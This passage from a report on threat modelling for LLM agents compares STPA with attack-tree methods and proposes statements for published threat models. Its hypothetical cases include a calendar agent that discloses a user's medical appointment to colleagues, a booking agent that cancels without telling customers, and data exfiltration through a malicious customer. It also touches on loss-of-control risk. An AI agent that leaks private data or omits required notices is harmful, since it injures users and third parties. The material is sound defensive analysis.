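3. For each control action, ask whether it could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or cut short.
4. Work out why each of these might happen, and change the design.

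In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In their example, the user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. With no attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

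The analysis begins with what people want from the agent. The user wants privacy, and the user's colleagues want to hear promptly about changes to events. Doshi et al. turn these values into rules that ordinary code could enforce. An email must not contain information that is private from its recipient, and the agent must send each attendee one email after every change to an event.

An attack tree could easily have led to the privacy rule, but probably not to the rule about notifying people. MATRA's trees for damaged data require an unauthorised action, and an agent that fails to send a message has taken no action. The calendar would be accurate, available and confidential, but a colleague would arrive at the wrong time. On the booking platform, the agent could correctly cancel an unpaid booking without telling the customer, who might then travel to a place that is no longer reserved.

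STPA also covers timing and order. For the developer's request to cancel old bookings, the team would consider what happens if a late payment arrives during the update, or if the agent stops halfway through the list.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that every part of a system can work properly and still contribute to a loss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives examples from a tool that uses an LLM to carry out safety analysis. When the tool's developers applied STPA to it, they identified hazards such as unlogged model calls, governing instructions that change between runs, and a report that the tool emails before anyone has resolved the report's errors. The changing instructions resemble the administrator's edit, but an analyst using STPA can find the problem without assuming that anyone is dishonest.

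The privacy rule from the calendar example would also close the gap in the malicious-customer scenario. If code checked that each email contained only data its recipient was entitled to see, the agent couldn't send the stolen records in an ordinary reply, whether because of an attack or by mistake.

This is weaker evidence for STPA than a direct comparison would be. Doshi and colleagues chose a small example and knew what they wanted to prevent. They checked the rules in a mathematical model of the agent, using a program that searched sequences of actions up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. But the rules work only if someone has correctly labelled which data is private. They had also not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

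A careful analyst could also add a missing notification to a fault tree, which NIST describes as the counterpart of an attack tree for threats with no adversary. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) says that such trees trace a bad outcome to a failed part and so tend to miss harm that arises from how the parts interact. STPA's main advantage is that its checklist always includes missing actions, so the analyst doesn't have to think of them.

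STPA doesn't estimate which problems are most likely, so MATRA is better for deciding what to fix first. NIST notes that an assessment can miss risks because of where it starts, and recommends adding a second starting point. The developer could use MATRA for the whole system and go through the STPA checklist only for actions that are hard to undo, such as refunds and deletions.

### What the extra coverage costs

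A longer threat model takes more work, and its numbers can look more reliable than they are. MATRA's scores rest on expert judgement. NIST warns that an assessment loses rigour when subjective judgements are hidden in its numbers, and recommends writing down the reason for each rating. Van hamme and colleagues use only three grades and show the rating of each route, so readers can see which ratings they disagree with.

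The rule of taking the highest and then the lowest value introduces errors of its own. If five independent routes to an objective each work 30% of the time, at least one works 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), but the rule counts only the best single route. If an attack requires three independent steps that each succeed 50% of the time, it succeeds 12.5% of the time, but the rule scores it the same as a single step. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact, so they also consider all feasible routes together.

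Nagaraja and Bahsi replace plain ratings with scores based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard for measuring how serious software flaws are. This lets them reuse data about known flaws, but where none matches an attack specific to LLMs, they make their own assumptions. The part of the standard they use measures how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw, so it doesn't suit accidents.

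Longer lists are also hard to use. Hong and colleagues applied STPA to a simple assistant that recommends hiking trails. With an LLM's help, they found 20 groups of people with an interest in it, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. They designed controls for three. The LLM analysed all the losses in a few minutes for under $2, and most of the remaining work was deciding what mattered. Users would want to know about some hazards, such as the assistant recommending a trail in dangerous conditions, but probably not others, such as the lack of a central dashboard. NIST allows an organisation to set a level of impact below which it won't analyse a threat further, and a published threat model could state that level.

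Misbehaviour is difficult to rate because its frequency is usually unknown. The developer could test the agent on a copy of the database, but 300 updates without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%. At two updates a day, that would be about seven errors a year. For rare and extreme events, there may be no data. Carlucci and colleagues reject numerical estimates for catastrophic loss of control partly because it has never happened. In such cases, describing the worst outcome the agent's permissions allow is more useful than guessing its likelihood.

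Some threats are beyond the control of the person writing the threat model. A developer who works alone has no second person to approve changes to the agent's instructions, and can't check the model provider's staff. A long list of such threats could distract readers from the ones they can reduce. But a threat the developer can't prevent may still affect a customer's decisions, such as which data to give the agent. So it seems sensible to include a threat if either the developer or the reader could act differently because of it, and to state plainly when the developer has accepted the risk.

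### Statements worth adding

Carlucci and colleagues treat gaps in AI developers' published safety documents as findings in their own right. For example, the documents describe incident reporting without specifying who is responsible for it. A maker could fill many gaps of this kind in a sentence or two, using facts it already has and no likelihood scores. A published threat model for an agent could state:

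- which threat sources the maker considered and which it ruled out, with a reason for each, such as "we trust the model provider's staff because we have no way to check them"
- who can change the agent's instructions, and who reviews a change before it takes effect
- the worst thing the agent could do by mistake with its current permissions, and whether anyone could undo it
- what the agent keeps after a session, for how long, and how a user can view or delete it
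- which actions the agent must never leave out, such as telling a customer about a cancellation, and how someone would notice if it did
- where to read about each threat the document doesn't cover, or that no other document covers it
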